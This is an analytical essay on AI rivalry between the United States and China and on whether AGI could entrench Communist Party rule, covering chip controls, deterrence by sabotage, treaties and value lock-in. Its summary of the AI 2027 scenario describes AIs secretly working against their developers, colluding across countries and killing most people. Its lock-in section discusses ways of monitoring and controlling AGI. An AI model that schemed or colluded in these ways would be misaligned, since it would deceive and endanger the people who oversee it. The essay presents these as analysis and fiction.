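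The controls probably both strengthen the Party's hold over AI companies and limit the computing power available to it, but at different speeds. State funds and closer supervision of companies can follow within months. The loss of computing power builds up slowly, and would matter most for things that hardly exist yet, such as AI that follows live video everywhere or does the work of millions of informants and police. The controls would therefore be a poor way to loosen today's repression, but they might delay a more automated kind. The delay would last only until China could make enough good chips itself, and the travel limits and the Party's influence over companies might well outlast the shortage that helped to justify them.

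Better evidence could change this judgement. If American pressure drives the Party's control over companies, that control should have tightened much more in AI and chips than in industries Washington leaves alone, and it should ease when Washington eases. So far it hasn't eased, as the travel limits came after the offer of H200s. Police purchasing records could show whether bureaus are cancelling AI projects, and whether they blame chip shortages or tight budgets. Researchers could also tell a random half of survey respondents about the chip controls and then ask all of them about the government, though people might be afraid to answer honestly.

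The February 2027 deadline will be another test. If Chinese companies lose the chips they rent abroad and their models then fall further behind, while police systems keep improving as before, the controls will have hurt China's position in the AI race without doing much to protect its citizens.

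## Proposals for the democratic side: a decisive lead, mutual deterrence or a settlement

Chip controls are one part of larger American plans for dealing with an authoritarian AI power. Some strategists want democracies to get so far ahead that no autocracy can compete. Others expect the two powers to restrain each other by threatening sabotage, or hope that they will negotiate limits. Most of these plans aim to prevent conquest or an AI disaster, and their supporters say less about what would happen to Communist Party rule in China.

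### Getting far enough ahead

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), former OpenAI safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made an early case for a decisive lead. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than any human, to compress decades of military research into a few years. He compares the resulting advantage to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours, with 292 coalition deaths to Iraq's 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. He also argues that a dictator who got superintelligence first could make his rule at home permanent, with robot police and soldiers that never disobey.

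Aschenbrenner therefore wants democracies to win the race and then impose safety rules on everyone else. In return for compliance, they would share peaceful uses of the technology, as the United States did with nuclear power. But the nuclear bargain never required governments to hold elections. A similar bargain over AI might stop the Chinese Communist Party from conquering other countries but leave it in power in China.

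Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants to use the lead to spread democracy. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, as quoted in *The Hopium Wars*, a critique of the plan by the physicist Max Tegmark, proposes that a coalition of democracies secure its own chip supply, build AI quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use the threat of its military superiority and the offer of a share in AI's benefits to draw in more and more countries. The isolated autocracies would eventually do better to "give up competing with democracies" than to fight a stronger enemy.

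Amodei also hoped that democracies could offer information and AI services that autocracies couldn't block, which might help citizens undermine repressive governments. North (2025), in *Some extracts from Dario Amodei's 2024 essay*, replies that authoritarian governments are good at controlling airwaves and handsets, and that even primitive AI can serve them well. The second point is hard to refute because most police surveillance needs few advanced chips.

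Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* sets out terms for joining the coalition. Members would share chips and defend one another, and they would have to reject AI-powered repression. The Party would therefore have to give up some of the tools that help keep it in power. The regimes that rely most on those tools would have the most to lose by joining. If some countries stay out, Amodei says, the coalition would be in the best position to "contain and outcompete" them.

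### What two years would buy

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that American AI could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028 if Washington closes the loopholes in its chip controls and stops Chinese companies from distilling American models. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. According to the paper, if Washington doesn't act, Chinese models will be only a few months behind, and China could gain an overall advantage by putting them to use faster.

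Even in the scenario Anthropic prefers, the Party still rules China in 2028. In 2029 or 2030 it gets AI comparable to the best American models of 2028. If models that good can automate much of the state's repression, the American lead will have delayed that automation by a year or two. A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year has about a 4% chance of falling within two years, and one with a 5% yearly chance has about a 10% chance. The delay has some value, but most regimes would outlast it. Amodei himself thinks denying autocracies chips can slow them by no more than a few years, because they will eventually make their own.

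The lead would have to do more than delay the Party's tools. If AI made the democracies visibly much richer, Chinese officials might begin to doubt their own system, as some Soviet officials did. The coalition could also use its lead to demand changes, but neither Amodei nor Anthropic explains why the Party would accept a demand that threatened its rule.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, rejects the choice between two scenarios. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he argues that it is a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to authoritarian repression becoming entrenched around the world. He also doubts that new models will change armies and economies within a few years. Electricity took decades to transform militaries, and Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate.

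Ding's historical cases may be a poor guide to AI, because AI may help design better AI in a way that electric motors never helped design better motors. Chinese police bureaus also adopted DeepSeek's models within months. But installing a model is easier than reorganising a police force around it, so Ding may be right that such deeper changes will take longer. In that case a two-year lead would matter less, and the Party's opponents would have more time than Anthropic expects.

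The people making the case for a lead also stand to gain from it. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants to deny chips, and The Decoder mentions its $200 million Pentagon contract and critics who accuse it of stoking fear to limit competition. Aschenbrenner founded an AI investment fund that manages more than $1.5 billion, according to Aalborg University. These interests are a reason to check their claims, but they don't settle whether the claims are true. Some of Anthropic's positions also cost it business. Chhabra (2025), presenting the company's views to the Senate, said it had barred companies majority-owned from places such as China, wherever in the world those companies are.

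### Fear, accidents and freedom at home

A race for dominance would give the Party a real enemy to point to. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that democracies should help their intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". The Party has told Chinese citizens for years that foreigners are trying to do this. Evidence from other rivalries suggests that such a threat makes a regime harsher but not necessarily longer-lived.

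Amodei would answer that American pressure adds little risk, because he thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism "may even be the default outcome within China" anyway. That is plausible for surveillance, which the Party was expanding long before the chip controls. It is less convincing for steps the Party has not yet taken, such as handing arrests to machines, because American pressure might frighten the leadership into taking them sooner.

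Tegmark's main objection is that companies will build AGI before anyone knows how to control it, so everyone would lose, including the winner of the race. A Western push for dominance would virtually guarantee a Chinese one, and both sides would then cut corners on safety in what he calls a "suicide race".

Aschenbrenner and Amodei reply that a lead makes caution possible. A leader two years ahead could pause for six months to make its systems safer, which a two-month lead would not allow. This works only if the leader actually pauses. American companies also compete with one another. Amodei says a common legal framework should restrain them, but admits that American policymakers have largely rejected even modest rules. Chinese models are only months behind, so the lead is still small. Ding adds that a large lead may not be safer, citing a theoretical study in which adding competitors sometimes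 reduces the danger.

The tools that protect a democracy could also weaken it. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, describe free societies as being in a "narrow corridor" where neither the state nor society overpowers the other. AGI could push them out of it by giving the state far greater powers of surveillance and control. Amodei, who shares this worry, would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and subject their use abroad to oversight by courts and legislatures.

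The American government has already resisted limits of this kind. In early 2026, Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* reports that the Pentagon threatened to commandeer Claude under a wartime production law or to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that the company refused to back down. The Pentagon then applied the label. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that a court in California struck down a parallel measure in August, but that a federal appeals court upheld the label in September by two votes to one. Companies in the United States can defy the military and challenge it in court, which is a check that China lacks, but so far that check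 has been weak.

The coalition is also uncertain. Washington temporarily banned foreign access to two of Anthropic's best models one day after Amodei published his June essay, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the European Union was still seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model in early July. Allies who can lose access overnight have less reason to give up trade with China. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* finds that Aschenbrenner's forecasts have been more accurate on computing and energy than on political coalitions.

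### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a different approach called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI data company Scale AI.

Under mutual deterrence, each power would watch the other's AI projects and sabotage any that seemed close to producing AI that would let the other dominate the world. The sabotage might begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil a model's training, then move to attacks on power supplies, with bombing the data centres as a last resort. Since both sides would know this, neither would expect to gain by trying to dominate. Hendrycks and his co-authors think something like this already restrains the powers, because data centres are hard to defend.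 To make the deterrence more stable, they want governments to spell out how they would escalate and to build data centres away from cities.

If it worked, this arrangement would protect the Party from what it has most reason to fear, an America so far ahead that it could dictate terms, and would protect the American system from China in the same way. But it would not protect people in either country from their own government. The threat of sabotage applies only to bids for world dominance, and police can monitor citizens with much weaker models than such a bid would require. Amodei warns that a balance of power could leave the world divided into autocratic spheres, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Citizens without powerful AI of their own would find it very hard to overthrow such governments.

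The threat of sabotage could also make a regime more repressive. A government that expects foreign agents in its data centres will vet its engineers, read their messages and stop them from travelling. China already does some of this. And if sabotage kept the United States from pulling far ahead, a wealth gap like the one that demoralised Soviet officials might never develop.

However, deterrence protects an authoritarian regime only from conquest. The Soviet Union had that protection and still collapsed. The Party could likewise fall to a coup, a revolt or a loss of faith, unless it used the years of protection to automate its police and army.

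The plan's biggest weakness is that governments may not know when to act. AI improves step by step, without a signal as clear as a nuclear missile launch, and an important advance may be a better algorithm that satellites can't detect. A government might attack a harmless project, or wait until it was too late. The power that is behind, currently China, would have the stronger motive to strike. Hendrycks and his co-authors can reply that deterrence doesn't require perfect knowledge, since a substantial risk of losing a data centre worth tens of billions of dollars may be enough. That seems right for a cautious government, but much less so for one that believes it is about to lose everything.

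### Limits that both sides can check

A negotiated settlement would replace the threat of sabotage with inspection. In a typical version, both governments would agree on a limit, such as a cap on the computing power used to train one model. They would declare their large data centres, account for their chips, and accept inspectors or devices that report how the chips are being used. If one government broke the agreement, the other would no longer be bound by it.

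Tegmark suggests a settlement that could begin without trust. Each country would first adopt AI safety standards in its own interest, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft. Companies could sell AI tools that people can control, but could not build AGI until they had shown quantitatively that it was safe. Once the United States and China both had such rules, they would have reason to harmonise them and press other countries to follow. Tegmark calls the result a détente.

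The Party has its own reasons to want such standards, because it has spent decades making sure the army obeys it and is unlikely to welcome a machine that might disobey. But Aschenbrenner thinks an agreement would break down, because a country that secretly raced ahead for a few months might win everything. Amodei sees no meaningful way to enforce one, and expects authoritarian countries to keep developing AI if democracies stop. Chhabra told the Senate that the Party wants dominance in critical technologies and does not seek coexistence.

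Clear evidence that an AI system had turned against its developers might change Beijing's mind. A comment included with *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a discussion of Amodei's essay, asks whether such evidence could be found in time. It may not exist until someone has built a sufficiently dangerous model.

Ding points out that the plans also conflict with each other. Tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation on safety, especially if inspectors relied on monitoring devices inside the chips. Chinese regulators have already questioned Nvidia about alleged security risks in its chips, and they would probably trust an American monitoring device even less. Anthropic argues instead that talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is well ahead. A strong position helps in bargaining, but the weaker side may suspect that any agreed limit would make its inferiority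 permanent.

A settlement might also keep the Party in power. Washington would need a government in Beijing that could honour the agreement, and might therefore prefer a stable dictatorship to a chaotic revolution. Washington might also stop criticising camps and censorship so that Beijing would not expel the inspectors.

The Soviet precedent suggests that this danger is real but limited. Moscow and Washington first agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals in 1972, and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, Western governments accepted Europe's existing borders, as Moscow badly wanted. The Soviet government promised in return to respect human rights, and dissidents across the bloc then demanded that their rulers keep that promise. A deal on AI could include similar promises about surveillance. But Soviet leaders needed people to run their police. A regime that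 used the calm after a deal to replace those people with AI would have less to fear from breaking its promises.

### What Beijing says it wants

China's official position favours international rules but not American leadership of them. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for AI to remain under human control and opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' development. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. China has also accepted at least one specific limit, when Xi Jinping agreed with Joe Biden in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

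The initiative also stresses national sovereignty, and Beijing treats Xinjiang as an internal matter. Beijing therefore seems to want a settlement that would limit the harm AI can do to states but leave each state free to use AI on its own citizens. Beijing would reject Amodei's membership terms for the same reason.

Some Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. In Beijing in March 2024, the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin joined Western colleagues in calling for red lines, including a ban on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. Anthropic acknowledges that more researchers in China are worried about safety, but notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of last year. The Party leadership would decide whether to sign an agreement, though scientists can make one easier to write.

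Chinese observers are also watching how far ahead the Americans are. After Anthropic unveiled Mythos, which finds software vulnerabilities, one Chinese security analyst wrote that China was sharpening swords while the other side had mounted a "fully automatic Gatling gun". Such fear could persuade Beijing to negotiate, or convince it that it must catch up whatever the consequences.

### Two endings for China

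*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional scenario, covers both possibilities. An American company leads the race, China steals one of its models, and a Chinese company stays a few months behind. The Americans then find signs that their newest AI is secretly working against them, and the story splits in two.

In the "race" ending, they keep using it because China is so close. The American and Chinese systems win their governments' trust and arrange a peace treaty that serves the machines. The systems later kill nearly everyone, which is the only reason the Party's rule ends. This ending treats China's leadership as a single player that fears falling behind and trusts its own AI. Factions, protests and doubting officials make no difference.

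In the "slowdown" ending, the Americans shut down the suspect system and build safer ones. China's AI is disloyal too, and it secretly makes a deal with its American counterpart. The two countries sign a treaty, but around 2030 pro-democracy protests spread across China, China's AI sabotages the Communist Party's crackdown, and a bloodless coup leads to elections.

For the coup to happen, the Party must have handed its security forces to a system it couldn't check, and kept too few loyal people to take over when the system failed. The ending also assumes that the coup leads to democracy. Most leadership changes in autocracies have not done so, and here the new government would be in power because of an AI that had just betrayed the old one.

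The scenario is fiction, but its second ending gives Chinese leaders a practical reason for caution. A leader who found it plausible would keep human officers in charge of the police and army, despite the long-standing risk that those officers might refuse an order.

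## Rule enforced by AGI, and whose values would last in a divided world

A leader who could trust his AI completely would no longer need those officers, and his system of rule might outlast him. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it feasible to build an institution that pursues its founders' goals for millions of years. Those goals could be almost anything, from preserving democracy to doing whatever a particular group of people would have wanted. The paper says little about how likely anyone is to try to build such an institution.

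### How an institution could keep its founders' goals

The founders would have to record what they want in enough detail to cover situations they can't foresee. Writing is a poor way to do this. The people who wrote the Bible, for example, left too little information for anyone to work out what they would have thought about a new technology. An AGI could discuss borderline cases with the founders at length and then give rulings on their behalf. If scientists learn to copy a human brain into a computer, the founders could even store copies of their own brains.

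Computers can keep such a record almost perfectly. Suppose a stored digit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping, independently in each copy. With three copies and a majority vote, the chance of a wrong digit is about 3 in a million, and with five copies it is about 1 in 100 million. A bomb or an earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would spread them around the world.

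The founders would also have to align an AGI with these goals, which nobody can do reliably yet. But Finnveden and colleagues think AGI could eventually be more dependable than people. Soldiers want to survive and be respected as well as to serve, but developers might build an AI with no competing desires. They could test it in simulated crises that tempted it to betray them, and might learn to read its thoughts.

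Even if an AI were stored perfectly, its goals could still shift as it learned about the world, so the institution could keep untouched copies of the original. For a difficult decision, it would start several copies, brief each one differently and compare their conclusions. It could also reset the AIs that did routine work to a tested state, and have fresh copies approve any proposal from a long-serving one. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research institute Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

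Some arguments might still make the copies disagree with each other or doubt the founders' principles. A cautious institution could keep its AIs away from such arguments. In the extreme case, it could forbid philosophy, or stop technological progress so that no unfamiliar dilemmas came up.

The last step is to have AGI do every job the institution depends on, from commanding troops to generating electricity, so that nobody could bring it down by refusing to cooperate. People could then threaten the institution only by attacking it, and it could watch them for signs of an attack.

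Using AI to watch everyone would be expensive at first. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight advanced chips, which together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. At that price, a full-time AI watcher for each of China's 1.4 billion people would cost about $120 trillion a year, roughly the world's annual economic output. But computing has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper each decade. Even at the slowest of those rates, the cost would fall to about $3.4 trillion a year after twenty years, and AGI might make China much richer by then.

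### What a rival would take away

In their claim about millions of years, Finnveden and colleagues assume a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic superiority, which neither AI power has. They suggest that most of the world's major powers might create such an institution together. Like Caplan, they point out that a world government would have no foreigners to worry about, an advantage that a regime with a rival power would lack.

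A rival would also make several of their methods much harder to use. They expect a dominant institution to find alignment easier because it could ban all other AI and then use systems that were slow and expensive but well understood. An authoritarian pole that did this would fall behind its rival. It couldn't safely halt technological progress while its rival continued, or hold its AIs at a level their supervisors could always understand. If some argument could persuade its AIs to turn against their founders, someone in a freer country could publish it.

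Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about stability in a civilisation that accepts complete stagnation, which neither of two rival powers could do. They think such a civilisation on Earth could quite easily keep its values fixed for millions of years. They are less sure that AGI's goals would stay fixed in a changing world. They know of no convincing objection to total stability, but they can't rule out every source of drift.

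Alignment may also fail from the start. Chinese developers have had only patchy success in training today's chatbots to follow the Party line, and a race between two powers would leave less time to find a better method. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that if people keep building more capable AI without solving alignment, misaligned systems will probably end up in charge. That would end the Party's rule, but also self-government in the rest of the world.

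### Rulers who don't die

A regime might solve the problem of its leaders' deaths without defeating anyone. Caplan thought succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Yet *AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimate by the researcher Anders Sandberg that ending ageing would add only about four years to the average dictator's time in power.

The average is low because most dictators lose power before they are old. The gain would be larger for the few who have already removed their rivals. In Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's data, death accounted for 31% of exits among rulers who had lasted at least twenty years. If death always made up that share of their risk of losing power, abolishing it would lengthen their remaining time in office by about 45%, which is a lot for the people living under them but far from permanent rule.

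Ending ageing would probably do more to preserve a ruler's policies than to preserve his regime, since autocracies usually survive when a ruler dies of natural causes. The Chinese Communist Party stayed in power after Mao died but abandoned much of his programme. If Mao had stayed healthy, Deng Xiaoping might not have been able to open the economy.

AGI could remove this source of change by speeding up medical research until people stopped ageing, or by letting a ruler leave behind a digital imitation of himself. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who uploads his mind in the 1950s and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. He thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if no outsiders interfered. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that copies of one person could come into conflict, because each would pursue its own happiness. An AGI built to serve the regime, with no ambitions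 of its own, would probably be a more reliable successor.

MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs whose designers choose their preferences, and thinks parents or governments may eventually be able to choose the preferences of children. A dictatorship could then create a population that sincerely supported it, and it would have little need for cameras or informants because nobody would want to rebel.

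### Locking in one country

MacAskill argues that a single country could set up AGI-enforced rule at home without dominating the world. Its system would last indefinitely if the country later became dominant or could keep a stable share of world power.

The second possibility depends largely on defence dominance, a state of technology in which holding territory is much easier than taking it. Nuclear weapons already give both powers some of this protection. Earlier advantages for defenders, such as castles and trenches, lasted only until someone invented a way round them. MacAskill thinks this pattern could end once people have invented nearly everything there is to invent. If defenders still had the advantage at that point, no new weapon would end it.

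He considers space the most plausible setting for permanent defence dominance. If star systems are very hard to conquer, whoever settles one first could keep it for ever. He calculates that the Sun's total energy output over minutes or hours would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, at close to the speed of light. Each could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base on arrival. A regime spread this way would be much harder to destroy than one confined to a single country.

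The two powers could also agree to leave each other alone and have AGI enforce the agreement. They would align an AGI with the text of a treaty, then verify that every military and police AI in both countries was loyal to it. This would require much better ways of determining an AI's goals than anyone has today, but it would solve the old problem that neither side can be sure the other will keep its word once the balance of power has shifted.

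Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, describes how such an arrangement might come about. It introduces *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts. In the scenario, the United States and China track down about 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect. Around 2040, when they are confident that their AIs are aligned, they give the AIs what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government, including control of nuclear weapons. The American president and China's paramount leader still decide everyday policy, but the AIs would refuse to help anyone who attempted a coup and tried to launch the missiles.

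Such a safeguard might stop a US president from seizing power that voters hadn't given him, but in China it might stop the leader's colleagues from removing him. Alexander notes that arms-control agreements tend to collapse, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. An AGI-enforced treaty might not collapse, so the negotiators' mistakes could last as long as the treaty does.

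### From ten years to for ever

A regime wouldn't need all these protections at once. MacAskill describes leaders who can count on staying in power for ten years and use that time to secure the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Finnveden and colleagues add that the leaders could make their position safe first and decide later exactly which ideology to preserve.

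Suppose a regime has a 10% chance of falling in its first decade, a 5% chance over the next 20 years, a 2.5% chance over the following 40, and so on, with the chance halving each time the period doubles. Its chance of never falling is about 81%.

Now suppose that a rival adds a constant 0.5% annual risk that the regime will fall, through war, subversion or the example of a freer life. The regime could then not last forever. Its median lifetime would be about 138 years if it faced no other danger, and about 101 years with both kinds of risk.

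| Years since the start | Risk of falling in this period, without a rival | Chance of lasting to the end of it, without a rival | Chance with a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 10% | 90% | 86% |
| 10–30 | 5% | 86% | 74% |
| 30–70 | 2.5% | 83% | 59% |
| 70–150 | 1.25% | 82% | 39% |
| 150–310 | 0.625% | 82% | 17% |
| 310–630 | 0.3125% | 82% | 3% |
| For ever | keeps halving | 81% | 0% |

The rival's threat therefore has to fade as well, and a slow decline isn't enough. If the threat were 0.5% a year when the regime was 100 years old and then fell in inverse proportion to the regime's age, it would be 0.25% in year 200 and 0.05% in year 1,000. Even with no other risks, a regime that reached year 100 would have only a 10% chance of reaching year 10,000, and it would almost certainly fall eventually. But if the threat started at 0.5% and halved every 50 years, the regime in the table would have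 about a 49% chance of lasting for ever.

All these percentages are invented, and nobody knows what hazard a freer rival would pose to an AGI-run state. But they show why defence dominance and binding treaties matter so much to the argument, since either could make the threat fade quickly. The threat would also shrink if the rival stopped being free. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill warns that democracies could well become autocratic once their economies and armies no longer need human labour. Officials of an authoritarian pole might then see nothing better abroad.

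### If one side outgrows the other

Two regimes with fixed values might still not keep equal shares of the world. Alexander gives the example of the American economy growing by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. After ten years, the American economy would have grown about nine times as much as the Chinese one. No economy has grown that fast, but if AGI made it possible, a modest difference in growth rates could decide the contest without a war.

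Space could have the same effect. The Sun gives off more than a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and MacAskill argues that the first country to exploit resources elsewhere in the solar system could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority. He expects a rule of "seizers keepers" in space unless governments agree otherwise. An authoritarian power that was slightly behind when this expansion began might be safe within its borders forever but have almost no control over the future.

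Values might affect growth. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people who care about the distant future as much as the present will save more, so their share of wealth tends to rise. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of MacAskill's earlier essay, asks whether several locked-in powers would go through something like natural selection, which would leave the future no more settled than the evolution of life on Earth.

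It's a good objection, but AGI could weaken the way competition favors some values over others. An AGI that served a fanatical ideology could build power stations just as well as one that served a liberal constitution, and it could be just as patient if patience would help. Finnveden and colleagues therefore expect values to matter much less to who wins than they did in the past. Each side's starting share of resources, and who gets to new resources first, would matter more.

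### Trade between two sets of values

If neither side could defeat or outgrow the other, they might bargain through moral trade, an exchange between people with different moral views that makes the world better in the eyes of both. *Moral trade* gives the example of Greg, who cares more about animals, and Paul, who cares more about poverty. Greg could start donating to anti-poverty charities if Paul became a vegetarian.

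Two AGI powers could do this on a far larger scale. Suppose they divide 100 galaxies of equal size, and each begins with half of every galaxy. How much they can gain depends on what they value.

| What the two powers want | Without a deal | With a deal |
|---|---|---|
| One wants a thriving society in the home galaxy and doesn't care about the rest. The other wants as many happy lives as possible, anywhere. | Each gets 50% of what it wants | 100% for the first, 99% for the second |
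| One wants blissful beings and the other wants wise ones. | Each gets 50% | Perhaps 90% each, if the same beings can be both |
| Each wants every galaxy for its own ideology. | Each gets 50% | Still 50% each |

The first row adapts an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, in which people with common-sense values take the Milky Way and utilitarians take all the other galaxies. The deal works because the first group's wishes are easy to satisfy. Moorhouse and MacAskill think superintelligent AI would make such deals easier by finding good bargains and enforcing contracts that nobody could break.

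The third row is the discouraging one, and it may be the most realistic for two rival ideologies. When each side wants as much as possible of something the other considers worthless, they have little to trade, even if their values look similar. Two people who worship different gods may have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist. Two nationalist governments that each wanted galaxies full of monuments to their own people would have the same problem.

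Moorhouse and MacAskill also think the same bargaining process could produce very different results depending on when it takes place. A ruler today might be content with wealth, safety and control of his own country. Once he had all of those, his remaining desires might be for things he could never get enough of, such as territory or followers.

MacAskill sketches an early bargain between the United States and China. China would let the United States develop superintelligence alone, and the United States would promise, in a way China could verify, to share the benefits and respect Chinese sovereignty. He argues that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. That is true for anyone who would be nearly satisfied with 80%. A leader who valued each extra slice as much as the last would be indifferent between the two, because the expected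 amount is the same. The bargain might well prevent a war, but it would also guarantee the Communist Party a place in the future.

### Threats

Bargaining also makes extortion possible. If one power cares deeply about suffering and the other doesn't, the second can exploit that concern by threatening to create suffering unless the first gives up some of its resources.

Carrying out even a few such threats could ruin a good division of resources. Suppose each power holds 50 units, and the humane one gets one point of value from each unit it uses well. If the other power uses 5 of its units to create suffering, and the humane power counts each of those units as a loss of ten points, the humane power's total falls from 50 to zero. Moorhouse and MacAskill also fear that people with better values would be less willing to make threats, and so would lose resources even if nobody carried one out.

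An AGI-enforced treaty could in principle forbid threats of this kind. But a ruler who expected to gain from making threats would have to be persuaded to sign, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think both sides might not accept such a rule. This clause might be worth more to a democratic power than a larger share of the stars.

### Would rulers keep the same values?

A ruler who stays in power forever may still change his views. Moorhouse and MacAskill report that a surprising number of people who read their drafts thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating an excellent future. In their view, with superintelligent advisers and unlimited time, he would work out what is truly good and then want to bring it about. If they are right, it might not matter much which of the two powers controlled more of the future.

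Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that rulers advised by AI would converge on the same values. Politicians choose advisers who share their general outlook, and a dictator could instruct his AI to share his. If there is a moral truth, he may find it so strange that he prefers not to learn it, or learns it and carries on as before. If there isn't, two rulers who each reflected carefully would have no particular reason to reach the same views. People today agree about a good deal partly because they have reflected so little, and much more reflection may lead them to very different views.

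Still, locking in a ruler is different from locking in his current views. A state whose AGIs obeyed one living man would be stable against everything except his own decisions, and he might later reform it or give up power. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that almost nobody may want to build an institution whose goals they couldn't change later. They also note that any group with strong views about the future will be somewhat tempted to keep it from straying from those views.

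New technology might let a ruler remove his own capacity for doubt. MacAskill suggests that people will eventually be able to edit their beliefs and preferences, and that a political extremist might make his loyalty irrevocable to prove it. A Party that already demands displays of loyalty from its officials could come to expect this of them. He also worries that the people most likely to become dictators are unusually sadistic or narcissistic, and that a world dictator would never have to face an opposing argument. In a divided world, a dictator with a free rival would still have to hear some.

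### What a democratic pole might get wrong

A country with elections can still make bad permanent decisions. MacAskill expects nearly all future beings to be digital, and fears that governments will settle their legal status before anyone has thought it through. Companies that own AIs have a reason to train them not to ask for rights. If some of those AIs can suffer, a democracy could lock in a great wrong with the approval of most of its voters. It could also ban things that matter enormously to a minority, even if hardly anyone else cares about them.

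Giving digital beings the vote would create the opposite problem, because whoever could copy them fastest would win every election. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, raise a similar problem for a coalition of countries that builds AGI together. They propose fixing each country's voting weight in advance, but admit the weights could become badly out of proportion as populations change.

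They prefer a coalition to a single country because any one leader might try to seize control. In their simple model, a democratic leader has a 20% chance of having authoritarian impulses. If a takeover required four such leaders to cooperate, the chance that all four have those impulses would be 0.16%, assuming the four are independent. The same economic shock or political movement could affect every country in an alliance, so the real risk would be higher.

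MacAskill's main remedy for such mistakes is to give important laws and institutions an expiry date. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members started with an interim agreement, began negotiating a permanent one after five years, and brought it into force four years later. A treaty between the two AI powers could also expire, which would at least reopen the question of how they divide the world, though a dictator has much less reason to accept a time limit on his own rule.

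### How bad would an authoritarian share be?

People who worry about permanent authoritarian rule disagree about how much would be lost. In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (2025), Oscar Delaney, posting as OscarD, tentatively expects people to live fairly well in a future led by the Chinese Communist Party. A government that nobody could overthrow would have less to fear from dissent, and might let people say more than they can today. He concedes that authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control even when secure.

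His larger worry is that such a future would miss out on moral progress. Over recent centuries, people have extended moral concern to peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals, and he thinks most of these changes began in the West. If the best futures depend on further changes that nobody has thought of yet, a few Party leaders are unlikely to discover them. He blames the system of government rather than Chinese culture, because Taiwan shares much of that culture and is far more liberal.

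In their argument about coalitions, MacAskill and Hadshar say that a good future needs many different moral views among decision-makers. Going from one decision-maker to a hundred million adds much more variety than going from hundreds of millions to everyone on Earth. This also suggests that a divided world with one democratic power would keep most of that variety on the democratic side, and trade could carry some of its benefits to the other.

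Wei Dai, replying to OscarD, is not convinced that the West is the safer choice. He says belief in eternal divine punishment is more common there, and someone who held it could use AGI to build a real hell. He also expects AGI to undermine Western government no matter where AGI is first developed, and fears that some groups would break away to found colonies under their own rules. He says he may slightly prefer a future that the Party dominates, despite his family's history with it, though he considers both futures extremely risky.

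David Althaus answered with a survey of more than 1,000 people in several countries. About 16–19% of the Chinese respondents consistently endorsed statements in favour of eternal extreme punishment, compared with 10–14% of the Americans. Wei Dai suspected that the Chinese respondents had answered less carefully. Althaus's co-author replied that the main results barely changed when they added back everyone who had failed the attention checks. Even so, the gap is small, and in an authoritarian state ordinary citizens' opinions would have little influence on what the leadership did with its share of the stars.
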